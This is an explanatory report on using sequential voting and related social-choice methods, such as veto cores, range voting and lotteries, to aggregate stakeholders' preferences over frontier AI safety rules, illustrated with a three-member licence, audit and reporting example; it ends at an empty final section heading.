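# Aggregating stakeholder preferences over AI safety policies through sequential voting

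## The decision, the members and the two voting procedures

Sequential voting chooses one option from several through a series of ballots, each offering a choice between yes and no or between two options. Parliaments use it to choose among rival versions of a bill, and a committee, a standards body or a panel of stakeholders (companies, researchers, officials, civic groups) can use it to choose an AI safety policy. The economist Duncan Black and the voting theorist Robin Farquharson began its formal study in the mid-twentieth century. Much of the work since then concerns the order of the ballots and how people can exploit it. Another difficulty is that a majority vote counts all members equally, even though some may care a great deal which policy wins while others would be almost as happy with their second choice.

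Suppose such a body must choose one of three rules for the release of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, which lawmakers call frontier models. With a *licence*, a developer needs a public authority's approval before it releases a model. With an *audit*, an independent body examines the model and the developer's precautions, but nobody has to approve the release. With *reporting*, the developer only has to notify the authority of serious incidents. The licence is the strictest rule, reporting is the least strict, and the audit is in between.

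Proposals by members of the US Congress in 2026 span a similar range, although even the loosest would do much more than require reporting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment and require models to meet government standards. All three would give the government power to block dangerous models, and none had become law by early December 2026.

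Such proposals include incident reporting as one of several duties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act combined it with independent audits and risk-management frameworks, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The SAFE AI outline combines it with mandatory safety frameworks and emergency powers to stop a model, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The three rules in the example are simpler than real bills because they separate duties that legislators usually combine.

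### Three members and three rules

The body has three members, A, B and C. Each member gives each rule a utility, a number from 0 (the worst rule) to 1 (the best) for how good the outcome would be for that member.

| | Licence | Audit | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Member B | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Member C | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

A and B might be safety researchers who want some outside check on every model and mildly prefer the stricter check. C might represent a small developer that can accept an auditor but could not survive a long wait for approval.

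These preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a line and each member likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. A and B both favour the strictest option. C favours an option in the middle, and C's preference falls far more steeply on the strict side than on the loose side.

The table gives both ordinal and cardinal information about the members' preferences. The ordinal information is each member's ranking. A and B rank the licence first, the audit second and reporting third, while C ranks the audit first, reporting second and the licence third. The cardinal information also shows how far apart the options are for each member. This distance is the member's intensity of preference, meaning how much the member gains or loses between two options. Between the licence and the audit, A's intensity is 0.1 and C's is 1.

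When members vote sincerely, a majority vote between two options depends only on how each member ranks them. The licence beats both the audit and reporting by two votes to one, and the audit beats reporting by three to nothing. The licence is therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. The audit has the highest total welfare, the sum of all members' utilities from the option chosen, with 2.8 against 2 for the licence. This makes it the welfare-best option, which much of the literature calls the "utilitarian winner". Majority rule chooses the licence over the audit, although this raises A's and B's utilities by only 0.1 each and lowers C's by 1.

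A majority that overrides a minority can still choose the welfare-best option. If A and B valued the audit at *x* instead of 0.9, its total would be 2*x* + 1, which exceeds the licence's 2 only if *x* is greater than 0.5. At *x* = 0.1, the licence would be the welfare-best option, with 2 against 1.2. Every member would cast the same ballots as before, so an observer who sees only the votes cannot tell the two cases apart.

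The totals also depend on the assumption that a unit of utility means the same amount of benefit to each member, which voting cannot confirm. The example gives everyone a scale from 0 to 1. If A and B had five times as much at stake as C, their figures would be 5, 4.5 and 0, and the licence and the audit would tie at 10. If they had more than five times as much at stake, the licence would be better for the group. Whether the audit is welfare-best therefore depends on the members' relative stakes, and a body that wanted to act on that result would need grounds for comparing them.

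### The amendment procedure

Parliaments commonly use two voting procedures, and both need an agenda, the fixed order in which options come to a vote. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) defines both procedures step by step.

In the amendment procedure, the members vote between the first two options on the agenda. The winner goes up against the next option, and this continues until no options remain. The winner of the last ballot becomes the decision. Three options require two ballots, and each additional option adds one.

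An agenda might list three options in the order licence, audit, reporting. Horan, in *Agendas with Priority*, represents such an agenda as a tree, with all three options at the root. The first vote, between the licence and the audit, leads to one of two branches, where members choose either between the licence and reporting or between the audit and reporting. The tree has four endings, and reporting is two of them because it is in the second vote whichever option wins the first. A member who votes for the licence in the first round is therefore voting for a second round between the licence and reporting.

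A member who votes sincerely chooses their favourite among the remaining options, or the branch of the agenda that contains it. In the first round, A and B sincerely vote for the licence and C for the audit, so the licence advances by two to one. It then beats reporting by the same margin.

The licence also wins under the other agendas. If the first vote is between the audit and reporting, the licence is in both branches, so A and B cannot choose between the branches by looking for their favourite. They vote instead for whichever of the two options on the ballot they prefer. The audit wins unanimously and then loses to the licence. If the first vote is between the licence and reporting, the licence wins and then beats the audit.

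### The successive procedure

In the successive procedure, the members vote yes or no on one option at a time, in agenda order. The first option to reach the adoption threshold, which is the number of yes votes an option needs, becomes the decision, and the members don't vote on the rest. With three members and simple majority rule, the threshold is two. If every earlier option fails, the last one on the agenda wins by default.

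With the agenda licence, audit, reporting, a yes at the root of the tree adopts the licence and ends the voting. A no leads to a second ballot, where a yes adopts the audit and a no adopts reporting. A member voting sincerely votes yes only if they prefer the option on the ballot to every option still to come. A and B prefer the licence to both alternatives, so they vote yes on the first ballot and the licence reaches its threshold.

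If the agenda is reversed, the process takes longer. Reporting comes first and gets no votes, because every member prefers something later on the agenda. The audit comes next and gets only C's vote, so the licence wins by default. The licence wins under all six possible orders, because two of the three members rank it first and no other option can get two sincere yes votes while the licence is still to come.

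A fourth option at the end of the agenda would add a ballot to every path through the tree under the amendment procedure. Under the successive procedure, as Horan explains, the members would face the extra decision only if they had rejected the first two options.

### Where the two procedures disagree

The running example does not show a weakness of the successive procedure, because its Condorcet winner is also the favourite of a majority. Bredereck and colleagues give a case in which three voters have different favourites. Applied to the rules in this report, one member ranks the audit first, then the licence, then reporting. Another ranks the licence first, then the audit, then reporting. The third ranks reporting first, then the audit, then the licence. The audit beats each of the others by two to one, so it is the Condorcet winner.

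Suppose the agenda is audit, licence, reporting. Under the amendment procedure, the audit wins both its contests. Under the successive procedure, only the member who ranks the audit first votes for it, so it is eliminated. The licence then gets two votes and becomes the rule, although two of the three members prefer the audit. A compromise that everybody finds tolerable does badly when members vote on it early, while they can still hope for something better.

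Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, states that when voters are sincere, the amendment procedure selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists, while the successive procedure may fail to. Bredereck and colleagues add that the successive procedure is guaranteed to select the Condorcet winner only if it is in one of the last two places on the agenda. Whether this counts in favour of the amendment procedure, as many writers hold, depends on what the body wants. In the running example, selecting the Condorcet winner means selecting the licence, which lowers total welfare by 0.8.

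### Which parliaments use which

Most European parliaments use the successive procedure, as Rasch notes in *Minority Rights and Majority Rule*. Bredereck and colleagues list Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway among them. The US Congress, the United Kingdom and several other countries with Anglo-American ties use the amendment procedure, as do Finland, Sweden and Switzerland. The successive procedure is sometimes called "Euro-Latin" and the amendment procedure "Anglo-American". The word "elimination" is ambiguous, because Yang records "elimination procedure" as a name for the amendment procedure, while some other papers use "elimination agenda" for the successive one.

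Legislatures also differ in how they order proposals. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) associates Anglo-American jurisdictions with a rule of precedence among proposals and Euro-Latin ones with a rule of extremeness, under which the most extreme proposals come up first. Some agendas used in practice follow neither of the two voting procedures in its pure form. Horan describes a broader class of agendas in which a new proposal may compete with some of the earlier ones but not others, so a single tree can contain parts of both procedures.

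In all of these, the options come in sequence and the members vote together, so A, B and C all vote on the first ballot before anyone votes on the second. The phrase "sequential voting" also refers to elections in which people vote one after another, as in a roll call or the American presidential primaries. Research on those elections focuses on what late voters infer from early ones, and there may be only two options. The single transferable vote proceeds by rounds but has no agenda, since each round removes whichever option the fewest voters rank first.

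### How intensity might reach the result

Members may vote strategically, which means voting against their sincere choice because they expect this to lead to a better final result. Members who know one another's rankings can work backwards through the tree. They predict the result of the last ballot, then treat the ballot before it as a choice between the predicted outcomes. In the running example, this reasoning leaves the licence in place because the licence wins any final contest it enters.

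Evidence on how often legislators vote insincerely is mixed. Bredereck and colleagues cite Enelow and Koehler, who found insincere voting in the US Congress, and a study of the Norwegian parliament, which found that successful insincere votes were very rare.

Sincere ballots reflect only how members rank the options, and so do strategic ballots among members who can predict everything. Strategic voting under uncertainty is one way for the vote to also reflect how strongly members prefer an option. If A does not know how the others will vote, holding out for the licence means risking 0.9 (the gap between the audit and reporting) to gain 0.1, so A may decide to back the audit.

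The body can also set the required majorities in advance, and require a larger one for an option whose opponents probably stand to lose a lot. If it has several safety rules to decide, it can give each member a limited number of votes to divide among them, so that a member who uses many votes on one rule has fewer for the rest.

The body could ask members how strongly they prefer each option, add up their answers and adopt the option with the highest total. Honest answers would select the audit, but A and B could get the licence adopted instead by reporting that the audit is worth nothing to them. Only a strategy-proof rule would remove this incentive completely, because it makes honest reporting best for each member whatever the others report. A Bayesian incentive compatible rule meets a weaker condition, that honest reporting is best on average, given a member's beliefs about the others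 and assuming the others report honestly.

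## Drawing up the options and finding out how strongly members care

The running example began with a fixed list of three rules and a known utility for each member. A real body starts with neither, and it has to decide who votes and which rules go on the agenda. If it wants to take into account how strongly members care, it also needs a way to find that out.

### Who votes, and on what

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses "stakeholder" for anyone an AI system affects, which often means the general public. Few of these people know much about machine learning, so the paper recommends that they deliberate before they state their preferences, or that advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators represent them. Its formal model leaves out the company that controls the system, because that company already has the final say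 over how the system works. C, the small developer in the example, would still belong on the panel, since it has no such control over rules for the whole industry.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest that a body that cannot ask everyone could choose a sample using the methods that select representative citizens' assemblies, or let stakeholders elect delegates. Some groups may deserve more weight than others on a particular decision. Bachmann and colleagues would also have a democratic process set those weights, such as a council that takes advice from experts.

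How an AI system is used is easier to vote on than how its neural network is designed. The design is too technical for most voters, although they may care about its consequences, such as energy use or whether anyone can explain the system's decisions. Bachmann and colleagues start with whether anyone should build an AI system for a given purpose. They want a separate decision for each purpose because companies often reuse a system for something new.

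A yes or no may be enough for that. Often, though, people's consent depends on how the finished system behaves. They might accept software that filters job applications only if tests show its bias is low. The body then has to choose what to measure and what result is good enough.

Bachmann and colleagues propose choosing metrics by multi-winner voting, which picks a fixed number of winners from a longer list. Some multi-winner rules guarantee each sizeable group a share of the winners. If the body wants five metrics and a fifth of its members care only about privacy, such a rule can give them one privacy metric, whereas five separate majority votes might give them none.

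For numerical thresholds, they propose procedures that use the median. Suppose five members state the most dangerous answers per 100,000 requests they would tolerate from a model, and they say 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50. The median is 5 and the mean is 13.6. If the most permissive member says 500 instead of 50, the mean jumps to 103.6 and the median stays at 5. When preferences are single-peaked, nobody gains by lying about their favourite figure. For example, the member who wants 10 could move the median only by naming a figure below 5, which would move it further from 10.

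The median is hard to manipulate partly because it doesn't depend on how strongly members care. If a threshold of 5 would be catastrophic for the member who wants 1, and the others saw little difference between 2 and 5, the result would still be 5. In the running example, the median of the members' favourites is the licence, so using the median would lead to the same choice as the majority's and leave C just as badly off.

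Bachmann and colleagues describe the joint choice of metrics and thresholds as an open problem and know of no earlier work on it. One difficulty is that the two depend on each other. A member might accept a looser limit on dangerous answers if the rule also measured how quickly the developer fixes them. If the body votes on complete packages rather than on metrics and thresholds separately, choosing three metrics out of eight, with four possible thresholds for each, gives 3,584 packages. A sequence of ballots can handle only a few, so whoever shortens the list has considerable power over the outcome.

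### The ARIA project on safety preferences

Some recent work on this stage comes from a project funded through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme set out to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check the behaviour of other AI systems against a mathematical description of what is safe. People first have to agree on that description and on how much risk to accept.

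The research topics in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, included how to combine the preferences of stakeholders whose goals and risk tolerances cannot be reconciled, and how to find out a society's risk curve. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation use such curves, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. A panel that drew one for AI would in effect choose a separate threshold for each size of accident.

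ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* later funded six teams. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads one of them, "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach". The project has supported work on several problems, including *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), which analyses two methods of training AI models on human preferences as if they were voting rules. In May 2026, *Safeguarded AI* narrowed its focus to cybersecurity and tools for proving software correct, though ARIA said that existing contracts in the part of the programme that includes Brill's project would not change.

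### What a survey shows about intensity

A panel might hope to learn about preferences from a survey before it meets. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

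Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. The other two features each had about a quarter of that effect, with people on average preferring governments to firms and international rules to national ones. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. People in China also leaned towards safety, but the difference was not statistically significant.

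People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them badly leaned more towards safety. Left-right ideology made little difference. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared an elite group, with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with people who had none of the three. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller in the elite group. This comparison was unplanned, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it matters for choosing a panel because senior professionals are the most likely to sit on one, and they may care less about safety relative to innovation than the public does.

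The 12-point effect is an average over choices, so it is a poor measure of how much any one person cares. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs, so the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the remaining pairs to produce a 12-point gap overall. That could happen if everyone leaned slightly towards safety, or if about a fifth of people always chose safety and everyone else ignored the proposals' aims. A body that wanted to maximise total welfare might treat these two cases very differently.

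The ratings come closer to measuring intensity, because someone who gives one proposal a 7 and the other a 2 probably cares more than someone who gives them a 5 and a 4. They are less useful for comparing people. Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than respondents elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg think reflects a different way of using the scale. They therefore prefer forced choices, which remove such differences but don't record how strongly people care.

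### Comparing strength between people

One person's intensities can be measured without comparing them with anyone else's. The standard method, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. A chooses between the audit for certain and a gamble that gives the licence with probability *p* and reporting otherwise. A's utilities are 1 for the licence and 0 for reporting, so the gamble is worth *p*. A should accept it once *p* reaches 0.9, which is A's utility for the audit. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so seven yes-or-no questions find the turning point to within one percentage point.

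The same questions would give C's utilities on C's own scale, so the body still has to assume how the two members' scales compare before it can add their utilities.

One approach is to add up raw ratings, which assumes that a point on the scale means the same benefit to everyone. Suppose one member rates three rules 7, 6 and 5, and another rates them 1, 4 and 7. The second member then has three times as much influence on the total. That is right only if the first member cares less about the choice, and they may just be a generous marker. Members can also gain influence by exaggerating.

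The alternative is to rescale every member's ratings so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, as the running example does. These two members would then have utilities of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, 0.5, 1, and the three rules would tie. This removes the generous marker's disadvantage. It also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst options, so a member who would lose a business gets no more weight than one who would be mildly annoyed.

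Another weakness of a scale from 0 to 1 is that an option's score can depend on what else is on the list. Suppose someone adds a ban on releasing any new model to the three rules. A and B give it 0.5, and C places it ten times as far below the audit as the licence is. C's score for the ban is then 0, and C's score for the licence rises from 0 to 0.9. This brings the licence's total to 2.9, above the audit's 2.8, so the licence becomes the welfare-best option although nobody has changed their mind about either. Hopeless options should come off the list before members set their scales, and simulations of voting procedures need to test more than one scale.

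Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, avoid the comparison. In their method, stakeholders say only whether a proposal meets their minimum standard, and the goal is to find a proposal that everyone accepts. Proposals can be mixtures, such as sending 90% of users' requests to a powerful model and 10% to a safer one. In one example with three stakeholders and three options, at least one stakeholder rejects each option on its own, but all three stakeholders accept a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15%.

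Sometimes no mixture satisfies every stakeholder, for example when one insists on at least 60% of one option and another insists on at least 60% of a different one. Choo and colleagues take this as a sign that the body needs better options, such as ones with added safeguards. The drawback of avoiding comparisons is that a single demanding stakeholder can prevent any agreement.

### Different wishes and different estimates of risk

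Even a perfect measure of intensity would mix what members want with what they believe will happen. The survey suggests that beliefs account for a good part of that intensity, since people who thought AI was riskier cared more about safety.

Suppose a licence causes delays that reduce welfare by one unit, but might prevent an accident that would reduce it by 100. One member thinks it has a 2% chance of preventing the accident, which makes it worth 2 − 1 = 1. Another thinks the chance is 0.5%, which makes it worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. These members want the same thing but disagree about a fact. Two other members might agree that the chance is 1%, but one puts the harm at 200 and the other at 50. The licence is again worth 1 to the first and −0.5 to the second.

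Both pairs would give the same answers to a question about intensity, but they need different treatment. If good evidence showed that the chance was 0.5%, the first pair would both oppose the licence, leaving nothing to vote on. The second pair would still disagree, because the licence would break even for one of them and leave the other worse off. Adding up the utilities makes sense for the second pair, but for the first it counts a mistaken estimate as a real gain or loss.

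Conitzer and colleagues point to separate research on voting to settle facts, where the aim is to be right and a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. A body can use that approach to estimate risk, and members may revise their estimates when they see how others vote. It can then vote separately on how much risk to accept. These two questions cannot always be fully separated. Bachmann and colleagues note that people may still dispute whether a system has met an agreed threshold, and the body may have to decide that collectively too.

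### Removing unacceptable options before the vote

A body can also shorten the list before the sequence of ballots begins. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a product of the ARIA project, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how a society should decide which options it consents to. Each member gives a utility for every option and says which options are acceptable. Anywhere from none to all of the options can remain, and a later procedure chooses among them.

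Dong and colleagues say an option can be excluded if too few members find it acceptable, if it burdens a minority disproportionately, or if another option is clearly better, for example when every member accepts one rule but some object to another.

An approval threshold removes any option accepted by less than a set share of the members, such as half. Dong and colleagues prove that, under a few mild conditions, this is the only kind of rule that judges each option without regard to the others. But it treats all objections alike, so three members who slightly dislike an option count as much as three who consider it the worst on the list.

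The Disapproval Veto Core deals with that by giving a minority a veto in proportion to its size. It adapts an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. Let *n* be the number of members and *m* the number of options. A group of *s* members can block an option if it meets two conditions:

- The number of options that everyone in the group strictly prefers to it, divided by *m*, is greater than 1 − *s*/*n*.
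- Everyone in the group finds the option unacceptable.

A larger group can block an option by agreeing on fewer alternatives that all its members prefer. The options that no group can block make up the core. For every option outside the core, the body can name the members who blocked it and their shared reason, which an approval threshold cannot provide.

Under this veto, the core can include an option that almost nobody accepts. Dong and colleagues therefore propose the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which replaces *n* in the first condition with the number of members who accept the option. A group's veto becomes stronger as support for the option falls, and an option that fewer than half the members accept always drops out of the core.

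### Three members out of ten

Suppose a panel of ten members is considering ten draft rules. One draft would ban developers from publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Seven members accept this draft, but the other three build openly available models and find it unacceptable. An approval threshold of one half would keep the draft on the list.

Under the Disapproval Veto Core, the three members need to agree on at least eight of the ten options as better than the ban, because the share must exceed 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, the share must exceed 1 − 3/7, or about 57%, so six are enough. The table shows what happens as the ban moves up the three members' rankings, if they all place the same drafts below it.

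| Where the three rank the ban | Drafts all three prefer | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 9 | Drops out | Drops out |
| Second from last | 8 | Drops out | Drops out |
| Third from last | 7 | Stays | Drops out |
| Fourth from last | 6 | Stays | Drops out |
| Fifth from last | 5 | Stays | Stays |

For the Disapproval Veto Core to remove the ban, the three members have to agree about the alternatives as well as about the ban. Suppose they all rank the ban second from last, but each puts a different draft at the bottom. Only six drafts then rank above the ban for all three, so the Disapproval Veto Core would keep the ban, although the Approval-Weighted Veto Core would still remove it.

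If one of the three came to accept the ban, the other two could block it under the Disapproval Veto Core only if both ranked it last, because two members must prefer more than 80% of the ten drafts to it, which means all nine others. A single member can never block a draft, because they would have to prefer more than nine drafts to it and there are only nine others.

### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues compared these methods on 1,048 sets of preferences from five sources. In the CoVal data, people ranked four AI-generated answers to ethical questions and said which ones were unacceptable. The political data come from surveys at real elections. For the kidney data, 301 people said how much eight features of a patient should count in deciding who receives a kidney, and the researchers applied those answers to 100 simulated patients. In the Moral Machine data, each of 137 countries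 counts as a voter on 100 policies for self-driving cars. The remaining sets of preferences are computer-generated.

Approval Relative Utilitarianism, one of the comparison methods, is close to a sum of utilities. It keeps an option if the members' average utility for it is at least as high as their average threshold for finding an option acceptable. The next table shows the number of cases in which each method kept at least one option that a minority could block under the Disapproval Veto Core.

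| Source | Cases | Approval threshold of one half | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 12 |
| Computer-generated | 600 | 115 | 3 |
| Political | 9 | 0 | No figure |
| Kidney | 60 | 37 | 27 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core never kept such an option, because its definition rules it out. The sum of utilities did fairly well except on the kidney data, where it failed in almost half the cases. In 41 of those 60 cases, it also kept a patient whom fewer than half the voters accepted. The CoVal result is weaker evidence about intensity, because the researchers had only rankings, which they turned into evenly spaced scores.

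The Disapproval Veto Core is too weak a filter for a safety rule on its own. It kept options with minority support in 52 of the CoVal cases, 347 of the computer-generated ones and every case from the other three sources. In the typical political case, only 4% of voters accepted the least popular option it kept.

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoids this but does not select for clearly better options. In 175 of the CoVal cases, there was an answer that everyone accepted, but in 132 of these the method also kept an answer that somebody objected to. Dong and colleagues fix this by adding a round of majority comparisons, in which an option that everyone accepts always beats one that somebody rejects. With computer-generated preferences, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core alone kept between 27% and 30% of the options, whether there were five or fifty. At that rate, a panel with ten draft rules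 would have about three left to vote on.

### What screening protects and what it costs

In the running example, suppose C finds the licence unacceptable, A and B find reporting unacceptable, and the members accept everything else. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, C just fails to block the licence, because C prefers two of the three rules to it and would need to prefer more than two thirds. Because only two members accept the licence, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core requires C to prefer only more than half, so the licence is eliminated. Reporting is eliminated because only C accepts it. This leaves the audit, which is also the option with the highest welfare.

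The body gets this result without comparing anyone's utilities. But the result depends on which options members call acceptable, and it can differ from the welfare-best option. If A and B valued the audit at only 0.1, the licence would be welfare-best, but C could still block it. If A and B still accepted the audit, it would survive screening and total welfare would be 0.8 lower. If they called it unacceptable, no rule would survive.

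The two approaches differ mainly in whether enough gains for some members can make up for a disaster for another. Summing utilities always allows this, while a veto prevents it. A body that thinks some losses are too great to impose on anyone therefore has a reason to screen options first, even though doing so will sometimes sacrifice welfare. The case for screening is weaker for a body that trusts its measure of utility and cares only about the total.

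The list of options can also end up empty. Suppose a panel has ten members and ten drafts, and each member ranks a different draft last and finds only that draft unacceptable. Each draft is acceptable to nine of the ten members, yet the Approval-Weighted Veto Core removes them all because it lets each member block one. The Disapproval Veto Core would keep all ten. A panel that uses the stricter method should decide in advance what to do if no drafts remain, such as writing new ones or keeping the existing rules.

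Dong and colleagues also assume that members tell the truth. If the three developers in the panel of ten only mildly disliked the ban and would honestly rank it in the middle, they could still block it by agreeing to rank it last and call it unacceptable. Members could lie in the same way under an approval threshold, but three of the ten could not defeat the other seven by doing so.

Whoever writes the list can influence the screening too, because a group's veto depends on the share of options it prefers to the one it wants to block. If the three developers rank the ban third from last, they prefer seven of the ten drafts to it, which is not enough for the Disapproval Veto Core. Adding one more draft that they all prefer to the ban raises this to eight of eleven, or 73%, and they can block it. If they instead rank the ban second from last, someone who wants to save it can add two drafts that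 the developers like even less. The developers then prefer only eight of twelve drafts to the ban, and their veto fails. The panel should therefore close the list and merge near-duplicates before anyone says what they find acceptable.

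## What a voting rule can and cannot learn about intensity

Once the body has closed its list of options, it could add up members' scores from 0 to 1 for each one, a method called range voting. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, note that this method always selects the option with the highest total welfare if members score honestly. However, members can often get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their scores.

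### Adding up scores

In the running example, A can get the licence adopted without B's help. If A scores the audit at 0 instead of 0.9, the audit's total falls from 2.8 to 1.9, below the licence's 2. Any audit score below 0.1 has the same effect. A takes no risk if the others vote honestly, because reporting is too far behind to win. C cannot counter this by exaggerating, because C's honest ballot already gives the audit 1 and the licence 0.

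*Optimal Voting Rules* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2016) quotes a 1907 letter to *Nature* in which the statistician Francis Galton discussed a council choosing a sum of money. Galton objected that taking the average would give "cranks" power in proportion to their crankiness. A scale from 0 to 1 limits how extreme a crank's rating can be, but in the running example A can still change the result without leaving the scale. People can also be tempted to rate strategically when developers train AI models on their ratings. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, lists this among the reasons such data may misrepresent what people want.

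Honest information about intensity would be useful. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) represents members and options as points in space and measures how bad an option is for a member by the distance between them. With rankings alone, the best rule that doesn't use chance can guarantee only that the members' total distance from the chosen option is at most three times the lowest possible. In the paper's model, members can also mark the places in their rankings where one option is much closer to them than the next.

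A rule can improve on the factor of three if members mark every such gap, but not if they may leave marks out. Even with complete marks, no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below two when there are three options and a mark means "at least twice as close". Abbaszadeh and colleagues do not model whether members would have a reason to place the marks honestly.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

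Other ways of counting the ballots don't solve the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that use members' rankings to choose a single option without any element of chance. As Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states it, every such rule has at least one of these properties:

- A member can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.
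- One member is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.
- No more than two options can ever win.

The theorem assumes that members may rank the options in any order. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that it covers ballots with scores as well as rankings. So if a body wants all three safety rules to be able to win, and wants no dictator, it cannot have a strategy-proof voting rule unless it uses chance or assumes something about members' preferences. Range voting, the amendment procedure and the successive procedure therefore cannot guarantee honest votes. A voting rule is not strategy-proof if even one member could gain by lying in a single situation, so the theorem does not show how often members would actually gain.

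The theorem would not apply if the body decided in advance to consider only the licence and the audit. A simple majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, since a voter can never gain by voting for the option they like less. But the body would still adopt the licence.

It could also rely on the members' preferences being single-peaked and choose the median of their favourites, which is again the licence. More generally, Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) note in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* that when preferences are single-peaked, a strategy-proof rule can use only the members' favourites.

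### Why strategy-proof rules ignore intensity

No strategy-proof rule without chance can respond to intensity. Suppose such a rule adopts the audit when A scores the audit at 0.9 and the licence when A scores the audit at 0.05, with A's ranking and the others' ballots the same in both cases. A prefers the licence either way, so if A's true score for the audit were 0.9, A would report 0.05 to get the licence. The rule would therefore not be strategy-proof.

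Ehlers and colleagues give this argument for any two sets of scores that produce the same ranking. It works for any number of options, including two. If the rule also treats members equally, a member who barely prefers the licence affects the result exactly as much as one with the same ranking who would be ruined without it.

Gershkov and colleagues trace this limit to the absence of payments. *Aggregation* describes the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each person pays for the loss their participation causes everyone else. Suppose utilities in the running example were amounts of money. B and C together get 1.9 from the audit and 1 from the licence, so if A exaggerated to get the licence adopted, A would pay 0.9 for a gain of 0.1. C's honest scores change the result from the licence to the audit, which costs A and B a total of 0.2. C would pay that 0.2 and still be 0.8 better off.

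Few public bodies would sell influence over a safety rule. Richer members could also pay more for the same benefit, so willingness to pay would be a poor measure of welfare.

### What chance makes possible

Lotteries allow a little more. Gibbard's 1977 paper shows that any strategy-proof rule combining rankings with chance must be a mixture of schemes in which only one member's ballot counts and schemes in which only two fixed options can win. For instance, the body could draw one ballot at random and adopt its top option. In the running example, this gives the licence a two-thirds chance and the audit one third, for an average welfare of 2.27, compared with 2 under majority rule.

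Drawing a ballot at random still ignores intensity, but other lotteries can respond to it. In an example from Ehlers and colleagues, a member scores their favourite of three options at 1, their least favourite at 0 and the middle one at *s*. The favourite wins with probability 1/2 − *s*²/4, the middle option with probability *s*/2, and the least favourite otherwise. The table applies this lottery to A, whose true score for the audit is 0.9.

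| A's reported score for the audit | Chance of licence | Chance of audit | Chance of reporting | A's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (honest) | 29.75% | 45% | 25.25% | 0.7025 |
| 0.1 (exaggerated) | 49.75% | 5% | 45.25% | 0.5425 |

Exaggeration makes the licence more likely, but it also makes reporting more likely, which A most wants to avoid, so A does best by giving honest scores. Even then, however, reporting wins about a quarter of the time. If the body drew a member at random and applied this lottery to that member's scores, average welfare would be 1.97, which is worse than under either majority rule or a randomly drawn ballot.

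Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen measure how much welfare strategy-proof voting rules that use chance can guarantee in the worst case, when there are three options and many voters. The best such rule that uses only rankings guarantees somewhere between 61.6% and 64.1% of the highest possible welfare, averaged over the rule's random draws. A rule that uses scores can guarantee more than 66%, but no strategy-proof rule can guarantee 94%. Information about intensity therefore helps slightly, but a public body would struggle to defend choosing a safety policy by lot.

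### A single yes-or-no decision

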